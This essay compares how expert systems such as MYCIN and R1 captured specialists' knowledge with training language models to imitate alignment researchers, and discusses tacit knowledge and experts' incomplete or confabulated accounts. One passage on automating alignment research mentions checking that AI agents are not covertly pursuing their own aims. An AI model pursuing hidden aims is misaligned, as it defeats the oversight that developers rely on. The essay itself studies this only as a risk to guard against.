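# What expert systems teach about automating alignment research by imitating researchers

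## Expert systems, knowledge elicitation and training by imitation

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying the knowledge of human specialists. Its builders question one or a few experts and write what they learn into the program by hand, usually as if-then rules. Researchers began building expert systems in the mid-1960s for tasks such as diagnosing infections and working out the structure of molecules, and companies adopted them for commercial use in the 1980s. The large language models of the 2020s, which generate text and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer, also get much of their ability from people, but they do so by adjusting billions of internal numbers until they can predict text that millions of people wrote.

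AI companies now want language models to take over part of the research on making AI safe. One way is to train a model to imitate the researchers who do it now. Expert-system builders tried something similar with doctors, chemists and engineers, and they left a long record of what they could and could not copy.

### The parts of an expert system

Expert systems are programs that apply "substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise" to solving problems (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986, *Expert Systems*). Engineers keep this knowledge in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine, the program that applies it. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) includes a rule from PUFF, a program for interpreting lung tests. In simplified form, the rule is that if a patient's airway obstruction and gas diffusion defect are both at least mild, and two measures of lung volume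 pass set thresholds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9 on a scale to 1) of emphysema.

The inference engine chains such rules together. In a common design, it starts from a possible conclusion, finds the rules that would establish it, and checks their conditions one by one. It can settle some conditions from the patient's data. Others are the conclusions of further rules, so the engine works backwards through those too. The engine contains no medical knowledge, so PUFF's engineers were able to reuse an existing program for infectious diseases by replacing its rules with rules about lungs.

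The rules come from an expert and a knowledge engineer, who questions the expert and writes the rules. Feigenbaum traces the title "knowledge engineer" to 1968, when the British researcher Donald Michie described his work as "epistemological engineering" and Feigenbaum shortened the phrase to make it easier to pronounce. Knowledge elicitation means getting an expert's knowledge through interviews, observation or structured tasks so that it can go into a program. Writers of the period often called this "knowledge acquisition" instead. Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, separates the two terms, using "elicitation" for knowledge that emerges without a plan, as when an expert thinks aloud, and "acquisition" for answers that the engineer seeks for a definite purpose. Most writers used the terms less strictly.

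### Why knowledge became the bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, held that a program's performance comes mainly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from the generality and power of its reasoning method. He argued that programs had to be "knowledge-rich", "even if they are methods-poor". This went against an earlier hope in artificial intelligence that a few powerful general techniques would work on many different problems.

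Feigenbaum based part of his argument on people, who are the best general problem-solvers known but are weak outside their specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist as well. The other part came from his group's programs. In one difficult chemical analysis, rules about mass spectrometry (which breaks molecules apart and weighs the fragments) would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the group added data from a second instrument and a simple theory for interpreting them, only the correct structure remained. The program gained new measurements as well as new knowledge, so this was not a clean test. But the group had not needed a cleverer way of reasoning, which was Feigenbaum's point.

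If a system's performance depends on its knowledge, then progress depends on how fast engineers can obtain that knowledge, and they obtained it slowly. Feigenbaum called the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. Much of what experts use is good guesses and good practice that are not in textbooks and that they cannot readily put into words (later writers would call this tacit knowledge). Feigenbaum was still fairly optimistic, because he thought a patient second party could uncover this private knowledge by working through many specific cases with the expert.

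Other accounts of knowledge elicitation are less hopeful. Vlaanderen points out that experts seldom have to explain themselves to someone who knows nothing. Even a teacher presupposes common sense and a shared vocabulary, and a program starts with neither. Shaw and Gaines (1996), in *Requirements Acquisition*, go further and doubt that the expert has a finished body of knowledge to transfer. In their account, the engineer and the expert build a model of the expertise together, and much of what the interviews produce did not exist beforehand. If they are right, a rule base was a theory of an expert rather than a copy, and it could be wrong even where the expert was right.

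### Imitation training

Imitation training means training a model to reproduce what people wrote or did, with no separate measure of whether they were right. Developers first do this in pretraining, where a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of demonstrations, such as problems with experts' worked solutions.

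Both stages use the same yardstick. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives it for a problem *x* and an expert solution consisting of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The formula adds up, over every token the expert wrote, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, based on the problem and the expert's earlier tokens. The symbol θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, which training changes to make the total smaller. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total, and a token to which it gave one chance in a hundred adds 4.6. Pretraining uses the same formula without *x*, so the model predicts each token from the preceding text alone. The average of this quantity over a body of text is the cross-entropy, and minimising it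 means giving as high a probability as possible to what people write next.

The loss formula does not measure whether the text is true. Suppose seven writers in ten continue a sentence with one word and the other three with a different word. The model's average loss is lowest when it gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whichever word is correct.

Fine-tuning narrows imitation to the people, or sometimes stronger models, whose work the developers want copied. The amount of data varies enormously. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language-model agents, describes how a model picks up the format, phrasing and general shape of a good answer from a few thousand examples. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model for command-line work, was fine-tuned on more than 290 billion tokens in two stages. Its developers counted the loss only on the assistant's responses, excluding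 user instructions and tool output.

Training by imitation is called behavioural cloning when the demonstrations are recorded pairs of situation and action, such as the state of the screen and the command the expert typed next. *Agentic Proposing* (2026) applies the same logarithmic loss to such pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats fine-tuning on expert text as another instance of behavioural cloning, since the text so far can count as the situation and the next token as the action. In both cases the model learns from a fixed set of expert records and cannot try actions itself.

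### Outcome training

Outcome training is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts a task and is rewarded for results that can be checked, such as a passed test or a won game. The reward can be very simple. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), an attempt at a problem earns 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of those that did better than the rest of the group.

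*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares the objectives of fine-tuning and outcome training. Fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of the responses that people gave, while outcome training maximises the expected correctness of the model's own responses. The checker may accept an answer worded differently from the reference. Outcome training therefore gives full reward to a correct solution that no person ever wrote down, whereas the imitation loss has no term for it. Outcome training takes more computation, however. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measured the energy used to develop the open model Olmo 3 and found that generating the attempts took more time and energy than the model updates that followed from them.

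The leading models of 2026 combine imitation and outcome training, and open models show the usual order. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer) and then reinforcement learning. Imitation comes first for a practical reason. The search agent in *What Broke & Why* had to train by imitation before its attempts were well-formed enough for a checker to grade. A research assistant trained only by imitation is thus a limiting case, but it is worth studying because outcome training requires a way to check results, and much of alignment research has no such check.

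### Alignment research and the wish to automate it

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For instance, they devise tests for deception, look for training methods that reduce it, and argue about what such tests can establish.

The case for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, fears that AI labour will greatly accelerate the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labour. He makes an exception for the case where making such systems safe takes little labour. Anthropic likewise wants automation so that safety research keeps pace. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, attribute the delay to the routine of proposing a method, running the experiment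 and checking that the fix works elsewhere. They call this a bottleneck, as Feigenbaum did with expert systems, but theirs is a shortage of researchers' time. Feigenbaum's experts had the time but could not put what they knew into words. A developer who tries to save researchers' time by training AI to imitate them runs into that same difficulty.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes automation as a leading proposal for aligning AI far more capable than people. In its sketch of how this might work, developers first build agents that can do experimental work and confirm that they are not covertly pursuing their own aims. Developers then use these agents to assemble the evidence that the next generation is safe, delegating more of the research each time. They hand over primary responsibility once the agents outperform humans at all the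 relevant tasks. The limits of imitation matter in practice for this last step, because an assistant that could at best equal the researchers it imitates would not meet the condition.

How far outcome training can help depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment is crisp because success is verifiable and experts agree on it. Deciding what a set of results implies about a future system is fuzzy, and human judgement on such questions can be systematically wrong. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, similarly separates empirical research, which he expects AI agents to take on soon, from conceptual research, which is harder to automate because it has no verifiable markers of progress. He counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual. Choosing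 a research direction is also conceptual, as is what researchers call taste, the judgement of which questions, methods and results are worth pursuing.

Cotton-Barratt's suggestions for automating conceptual work include curating data for fine-tuning and extracting more signal from existing conceptual research, both of which rely on imitation. Bowkis and colleagues favor other methods, either training agents on checkable tasks and relying on the skill to transfer, or giving human supervisors better ways to judge. They consider neither solved.

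### Three routes from expert to machine

Knowledge engineers built expert systems chiefly from what experts said in interviews and in comments on test cases. Behavioural cloning trains a machine on what experts did. Outcome training uses whether the result worked, so it needs no expert once somebody has built a way to check results.

Real systems mix these categories. Pretraining text is mostly things that people said, but it also includes computer code and other direct products of their work. A research paper falls between the two, because it is a researcher's own account of the work, usually with the failed attempts left out. Rewarding a model for pleasing an expert reviewer looks like outcome training, but the signal is still something an expert said, and it carries the expert's mistakes. *Agentic Proposing* took its demonstrations from a teacher model and kept only those whose end product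 passed an automatic check, which adds some information about results to what is otherwise plain copying.

Some researchers deliberately tried to combine what experts said with what they did. Tom Gruber, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in the 1980s, used a program that recorded experts' work and prompted them to justify their decisions. He remarks in *Knowledge Acquisition* that present-day machine learning systems learn from examples of people solving problems "without justification".

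*What Broke & Why* argues that a system that learns only from what its source experts say and do can at best match them, because it copies their steps without learning why those steps were good. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) are more guarded in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. They write that imitation is not generally meant to outperform the expert, though some methods add a mechanism for improving on poor demonstrations, and a good imitator can handle unfamiliar cases that resemble the ones it has seen.

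The claim that an imitator cannot surpass its source is most convincing for one demonstrator and one task, which is roughly the situation of an expert system built from a single expert. It is less obvious for a model trained on millions of people, each of whom knows things the others do not. Such a model might outperform each of them individually, by combining what they know or making fewer mistakes, and still be unable to find anything that was beyond all of them. For alignment research, the limit set by the whole group is more serious than the limit set by any one expert, because the problem people most want to hand over is one that no source expert has solved.

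## How experts' knowledge was turned into rules, and where it worked

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on severe infections. A group at Stanford University began work on it in 1972 and kept an unusually full record of how doctors' knowledge went into it. The program first covered bacteria in the blood and later meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A doctor at a terminal answered questions about a patient, and MYCIN then listed the likely organisms and recommended drugs. The task was hard because these patients often need treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism.

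### The elicitation cycle

Building an expert system began with choosing a suitable task. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 volume on MYCIN, gives several criteria. The possible answers should form a fixed list (120 organisms in MYCIN's case). The program should only have to explain one snapshot of data, not a continuous stream. Experts should need some time to reason about a case, but not dozens of hours, and a limited vocabulary should be enough to describe it.

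The knowledge engineer and the expert then named the relevant concepts and worked out how they related. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the same volume, this was the most difficult part. The engineer had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions, and the expert had to go beyond the vocabulary specialists use with novices, which is probably too crude for solving hard cases.

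The expert and the engineer then developed the rules in a repeated cycle. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change, and the engineer edited the rule base and reran old cases to see whether the change had broken anything. If it had, they discussed the problem and revised the rules again. If not, the expert tried new cases until the system got one wrong, and the cycle began again. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases had turned up no problems.

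Cases mattered because experts found it easier to correct a particular mistake than to state their knowledge in the abstract. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, contrasts two ways of questioning a doctor. One is to ask what knowledge the program should have about a patient. The other is to show the doctor a case the program got wrong, with all the facts and rules it used, and ask what the doctor knows that would have prevented the mistake. D'Agapeyeff, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, noticed the same effect in commercial work. When an unfamiliar combination of circumstances made a program fail, the expert would sometimes state, apparently without thinking, a rule involving factors the engineer had never heard of.

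The cycle was slow, so the Stanford group set up a library of test cases that the computer could run overnight. But in the early years they spent much of their time rewriting the program itself so it could use new kinds of knowledge the experts had suggested.

They had also assumed that an expert could add a rule without looking at the others, but some experts needed to see similar rules before they could judge how strong the new one should be. They had assumed that experts could ignore how the program applied the rules, but an expert sometimes had to understand what a rule would do to the final answer. When several experts contributed and used different concepts, the group had no tool for reconciling those concepts. Its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the knowledge base consistent.

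### A rule and its certainty factor

MYCIN's knowledge base eventually held about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts in tables. Rule 200, a typical one, applies to an organism that came from the blood, is rod-shaped, is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye of a standard laboratory stain), grows without oxygen, and probably entered the body through the gut. Under the rule, these findings are strongly suggestive evidence, 0.9 on a scale up to 1, that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The expert typed each rule in stylised English, and the program translated it into code and then back into English so that the expert could check the result.

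The 0.9 is a certainty factor. The engineers obtained these numbers by asking experts how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew that the conditions were true. For a conclusion *h* and favourable evidence *e*, a certainty factor roughly corresponds to

$$\frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

The certainty factor is the rise in probability that the evidence produces, divided by the largest rise possible. If the evidence raises the probability of an infection from 0.2 to 0.6, the rise is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so the certainty factor is 0.5.

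Often several rules supported the same conclusion. MYCIN combined two favourable certainty factors, *x* and *y*, with the formula

$$x + y(1 - x)$$

Suppose one rule supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.7 and another supports it with 0.4. The first leaves a gap of 0.3 below full certainty, and the second closes four tenths of that gap, so the total is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The order of the rules doesn't change the total.

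The formula works badly when many weak rules apply at once. Thirteen rules of 0.3 each would combine to 0.99, even if most of them rested on the same fact. The engineers tried to prevent this double counting by grouping related evidence into single rules. MYCIN also ignored any conclusion whose combined score was 0.2 or less, to spare doctors pointless questions. Two rules of 0.1 combine to only 0.19, so they could not put an organism on the list. Experts knew about the threshold and sometimes set their numbers with it in mind.

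*Major Lessons* concedes that the attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory failed. The numbers mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous leaving it untreated would be, because the infectious disease experts were unwilling or unable to give the two separately. This did little harm in practice. Experts needed only four or five degrees of strength, and it hardly mattered whether a rule used 0.7 or 0.8. MYCIN had to find a group of organisms worth treating, so a rough ranking was enough. A task that required the single best answer would have depended much more on the exact numbers.

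### Tracing a wrong answer to its rule

Randall Davis, of the Stanford group, wrote the program TEIRESIAS to help an expert correct MYCIN without a knowledge engineer. It kept a record of every rule MYCIN had used or tried in a consultation and led the expert backwards through this record from a wrong answer to its cause.

In Davis's example, MYCIN concluded that a patient's infection might come from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert objected that *Pseudomonas* should not be there and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were missing. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule that had produced *Pseudomonas*. This rule applied only if the organism's family was unknown. The expert said that the rule was correct but should not have applied here, because MYCIN should have been able to infer the family, Enterobacteriaceae.

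TEIRESIAS next listed two rules that could have established the family, and the condition that made each one fail. One required the patient to have caught the infection in hospital. The expert agreed that both rules were correct and had rightly failed, so a rule had to be missing. The expert then typed a new one, based on the type of infection and a sample from a part of the body that is normally sterile.

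The expert first had to correct TEIRESIAS's interpretation of the new rule. The program compared the rule with existing rules on the same subject and found that most of them mentioned how the organism had entered the body. It suggested adding a condition about this, and the expert accepted. When MYCIN ran the case again, all three errors were gone. The new rule established the organism's family, which blocked *Pseudomonas* and allowed another rule to add *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

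The demonstration was easier than real debugging. Davis had created the error himself by deleting a rule, so he knew that a single missing rule was the cause. He acknowledged that adding one rule at a time suited the late stages of a project, when a knowledge base had only small gaps. TEIRESIAS also relied on the program having a sound basic design and on the expert being able to recognise and state the missing knowledge.

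The infectious disease specialists working with the group never used the whole program routinely. *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems* (Nwana, Paton and colleagues, 1991) says this was largely because its users had to understand how expert systems work. *Major Lessons* adds that as a field became more complex, experts seemed to have less time for such tools. The group reported that its attempts to manage without knowledge engineers were largely unsuccessful.

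### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its knowledge of meningitis picked difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a junior hospital doctor) and a medical student all recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

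Eight specialists from other institutions judged the results. For each case, they wrote their own recommendation, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one of the ten prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable (out of 80) | Cases accepted by most judges (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
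|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings, the highest total, but the best faculty specialist received 50, a small difference over ten cases. Yu and colleagues' statistical test shows that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally well, but not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed about as well as they did.

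The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin alone, as four of the judges had done, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the recommendation unacceptable. A score of 65% therefore does not mean that 35% of MYCIN's advice was wrong. Doctors later identified the organism in each patient, so the treatments could also be checked against the actual infections. By that measure, MYCIN's treatment would have worked in all ten cases, and so would the treatments chosen by three of the five faculty specialists. The hospital's doctors also covered every organism, but they tended to do it by prescribing several broad-acting drugs at once.

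Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's performance partly to its thoroughness. Once someone had added a rare disease, it stayed in the program, and the program checked every risk factor each time. The builders also drew its rules from published case series, recent journal articles and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals, as well as from conversations with specialists. In one case the best treatment appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, and MYCIN's rules already included it. So the program could match the specialists without reproducing how any one of them thought.

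### Why doctors never used it

The group had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978, a year before the evaluation was published. *Major Lessons* calls their original belief the "better mousetrap" theory, the idea that if they built a program that solved an important problem well, others would adopt it.

One obstacle was the time a consultation took. MYCIN usually asked 50 or 60 questions, and few doctors wanted to type that many answers when they could telephone a specialist. Some of the information was already on other computers in the same building, but MYCIN had no connection to them. Doctors could not volunteer an important fact until the program asked for it. MYCIN also ran only on expensive research computers, and it covered too few diseases to justify the cost.

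The project also faced social obstacles. The group worked at a teaching hospital, where doctors may have needed less help choosing antibiotics and did not want it. Doctors elsewhere might have benefited more, but the designers did not work with them daily. Funding was also hard to get, because medical agencies wanted a finished product while the researchers still had basic problems to solve. After three years of support from the US National Institutes of Health, only the computer science side of the project received money.

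These obstacles had little to do with the quality of MYCIN's advice, which the evaluation was designed to judge separately from everything else that would affect its use.

### R1 at Digital Equipment

R1, which its users called XCON, went into regular use at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. Digital let its customers choose from hundreds of parts, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Before assembly, someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part and cable would go. Digital had tried several times to write an ordinary program for this and failed each time.

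John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took up the problem in December 1978. According to *The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981), Dick Caruso, an engineer at Digital, had already done much of the early work. Caruso had split the task into smaller steps, and he supplied two detailed manuals. With these and some telephone calls, McDermott built a prototype of about 250 rules in three months. By April 1979 it could handle simple orders.

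One of R1's rules concerns fitting electronic modules into a cabinet. If the chosen module connects several terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, the program checks the panel space. A typical order took about 1,000 such steps, each with three possible ways to continue on average. As long as R1 placed parts in the right order, its rules contained enough information to make each choice correctly the first time, so it did not have to search through the alternatives or undo earlier decisions.

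McDermott then followed much the same cycle as the MYCIN group. Experts at Digital looked over R1's diagrams and explained what was wrong, and making a correction usually reminded them of related rules. By September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules. McDermott had guessed in the spring that the prototype had half the knowledge it needed, but special situations turned out to need twice as many rules as the basic task.

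In a formal trial that autumn, six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and about one hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. All but two concerned details that human configurers did not normally work out in advance. Digital began using R1 in January 1980, after less than one person-year of work on the program.

R1's performance over the following months disappointed many people at Digital, who had expected it to get at least 90% of orders right. Between May and December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. These reports were divided fairly evenly among five causes. Two of them, wrong input and confusion by the person reporting, were not R1's fault. The other three were errors in the descriptions of parts, incorrect rules and missing rules, which suggests that R1 was at fault in roughly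 a quarter of orders. R1 had been given only a tiny fraction of the possible orders when it passed its trial, and McDermott concluded that it was still a very inexperienced configurer.

Some of the trouble came from a misunderstanding of how the factories worked. R1 added missing parts to incomplete orders, which had been one of the main reasons for building it. But when factory staff received an incomplete order, they assembled what they could and asked the customer about the rest, so R1's diagrams were useless for assembling about a fifth of orders. The programmers changed R1 to configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without.

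Looking after R1 soon took far more people than writing the original program had. By the end of 1980 Digital had a group of 12 doing it. Some collected data on parts, others maintained the rules, and others improved the way information reached the program. Those who maintained the rules needed about three months to learn the programming language. Meanwhile, McDermott and his colleagues had spent four person-months rewriting R1 to remove duplication, which cut it to about 500 rules. It then grew to about 850 as they added abilities and filled gaps.

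The investment seems to have paid off. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. It also says that R1 needed expensive rewriting to keep it working.

### Two systems built on one person

MYCIN and R1 drew on several experts. INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh, relied mainly on one physician, Jack Myers, and attempted a far larger task, diagnosis across all of internal medicine. Its knowledge base described about 500 diseases. For each disease, it listed the typical findings and scored how strongly each finding suggested the disease and how often patients with the disease had it. The program used these scores to rank possible diagnoses. Myers and his colleagues compiled the disease profiles from the medical literature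 and his own experience. The program contained much of what he knew about diseases but only a simplified version of how he reasoned about a patient.

Randolph Miller, Harry Pople and Myers published an evaluation of INTERNIST-I in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1982. They ran the program on 19 difficult published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which had 43 confirmed diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-I found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal found 35. Miller and his colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. It could not reason about anatomy or about how an illness developed over time, and it sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause.

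The Pittsburgh group later reused the program's disease profiles in Quick Medical Reference, a tool that let doctors look up diseases and findings and do more of the diagnosis themselves.

The oil-services company Schlumberger based its Dipmeter Advisor on the methods of one of its best interpreters, J. A. Gilreath. A dipmeter is an instrument that engineers lower into an oil well to measure how the layers of rock tilt. Gilreath could infer features such as faults and old river channels from the pattern of tilts at different depths. The builders turned his methods into about 90 rules.

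The rules captured a recognisable part of Gilreath's skill, but they relied on other software to find the patterns in the raw measurements first. Human interpreters also wanted to examine the data and correct the program's conclusions, and the rules became one component of a workstation for them. In 1984 Reid Smith, a researcher at Schlumberger, reported that the user interface made up 42% of the code and the knowledge base 22%.

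### What the successes had in common

MYCIN and R1 both had narrow tasks, and that narrowness probably mattered most to their success. McDermott nearly began R1 with Digital's older PDP-11 computers instead of the newer VAX model. The PDP-11 had more than ten times as many parts, and the rules for combining them were less clear. McDermott thought that Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if he had started with the PDP-11, even though the two tasks were almost identical in the abstract.

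Both systems also had a vocabulary that experts already shared, such as names of organisms or part numbers. Digital's vocabulary was stable only in the short run because the company kept introducing new products, which is one reason R1 needed permanent staff. A stable vocabulary therefore made an expert system cheaper to maintain, but a company could manage without a stable vocabulary if it was willing to pay for the extra work.

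Being able to check the answers also helped. Laboratories eventually identified the organism in a patient's blood, and technicians had to build the computer that R1 had configured. Each error they found could lead to a better rule. In alignment research, only crisp tasks offer such checks, and fuzzy tasks also lack a fixed list of possible answers.

Finally, the experts stayed involved, which d'Agapeyeff considered decisive. Drawing on his company's experience with about 2,000 knowledge bases, he wrote that willing experts could produce more rules than an engineer could absorb, while a project whose expert management had forced to take part would very probably fail. In one of the company's experiments, 18 family doctors spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four common conditions and agreed on draft rules. His company sold the tools for this work, and he admitted that most of his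 evidence was anecdotal. But his view fits with a British survey, cited by Nwana and colleagues, in which developers said that getting knowledge out of experts was less of a problem than organising it afterwards.

INTERNIST-I met most of these conditions. It had a committed expert, an established medical vocabulary and cases with confirmed diagnoses, but its task was broad, and it fell well short of the best doctors. This suggests that an involved expert and good feedback cannot make up for too wide a field. However, this is only one case, and INTERNIST-I also reasoned differently from MYCIN, so its method may explain part of the shortfall.

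A task had to suit the rules as well as be narrow. The Stanford group tried to reuse MYCIN's framework to monitor patients on breathing machines, a narrow task with plenty of expert knowledge available. But the patients' condition kept changing, and the framework had no good way to revise its conclusions as new data arrived, so the group abandoned it for that purpose. Even within MYCIN, choosing a combination of drugs did not fit the usual rules, and the programmers had to write special procedures for it.

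## What experts know but cannot state

The experts who worked on MYCIN and R1 often came up with a missing rule as soon as they saw the mistake it would have prevented. Showing experts such mistakes recovers knowledge they can put into words when prompted, but other knowledge is harder to get. As a skill becomes automatic with practice, experts stop noticing its steps. People who explain a decision afterwards sometimes make up a plausible reason without realising it. Experts also leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. And some knowledge is part of the shared practice of a profession or laboratory, so no single member could state it.

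The gaps in an expert's account need different remedies. A better interview may bring out something the expert thought too obvious to mention, but a step the expert no longer notices may appear only in a recording of the work.

### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how they do it. Another of his examples, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers towards that side. Polanyi calculated that, for a given tilt, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs to turn only a quarter as sharply. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and nobody could learn to ride by memorising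 it.

An engineer who worked out the rule for balancing a bicycle could build it into a robot, even if no cyclist could state it. But Polanyi also held that all stated knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, because someone has to understand the words and see how they apply.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. One of them, relational tacit knowledge, consists of things people could say but don't. They may be keeping a secret, may wrongly assume that the listener already knows, or may not have noticed that some detail matters. People could in principle write all of this down, and a large collection of texts may contain much of it, since one author sometimes mentions what another left out.

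Somatic tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to balance a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. An interview will mostly miss it. A recording could capture it if it included both what the person did and what they were responding to. A video of a surgeon shows the hand moving but not the resistance the surgeon feels.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, where riders follow customs about who gives way, and these customs differ between countries and change over time. He argued that machines could not acquire such knowledge without taking part in social life. Language models have weakened this argument, because fluent use of language was one of his main examples of collective knowledge and the models learned it largely from text. But a body of text omits customs that people follow without writing about them, and its record of other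 customs goes out of date as they change.

### The steps surgeons leave out

Researchers can count the steps that expert surgeons omit when they explain an operation by comparing each surgeon's account with a list of the steps. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They compiled a list of 46 steps from interviews with three other surgeons.

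| Type of step | Steps on the list | Steps omitted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

On average, the experts explained how to carry out an action in only 3.6 of the 27 cases. The researchers then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis, a structured method of questioning experts about the actions and decisions in a task. The experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps before any prompting and 31 after it, which left about a third of the steps unmentioned.

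The study probably overstates the gap somewhat. The researchers compared transcripts with the list, so a step that a surgeon demonstrated without describing would have counted as omitted. The list also combined the accounts of three other surgeons, and a teacher might have left out a step he or she considered unnecessary. Even so, the experts were giving lessons and trying to be complete.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* reports a similar result for an emergency shunt, another trauma operation. Surgeons who described it without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. A structured interview with one surgeon produced a more accurate and complete description than several surgeons' unaided accounts. Only one surgeon was interviewed this way, so part of the difference could have come from that surgeon.

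In both studies, the surgeons left out most of the decisions. This is a problem for anyone who wants to automate a skill, because a list of actions is of little use to someone who does not know when each one applies.

### Reasons made up afterwards

A false explanation is harder to detect than an omission, which at least leaves a visible gap. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often give false explanations. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Position also affected choices in a version with 378 people and four different nightgowns.

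In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

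Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking back at what happened in their minds. In an experiment that supports this, 152 students read an emotional scene from a novel, some without a passage describing a messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the effect. Students who had not read it predicted the same effect, so both groups seem to have shared a theory about what makes writing moving.

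These experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. A student who said that his mother used Tide may have named the main cause and left out only the word pair. Shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. Choosing between identical stockings is also very different from diagnosing meningitis.

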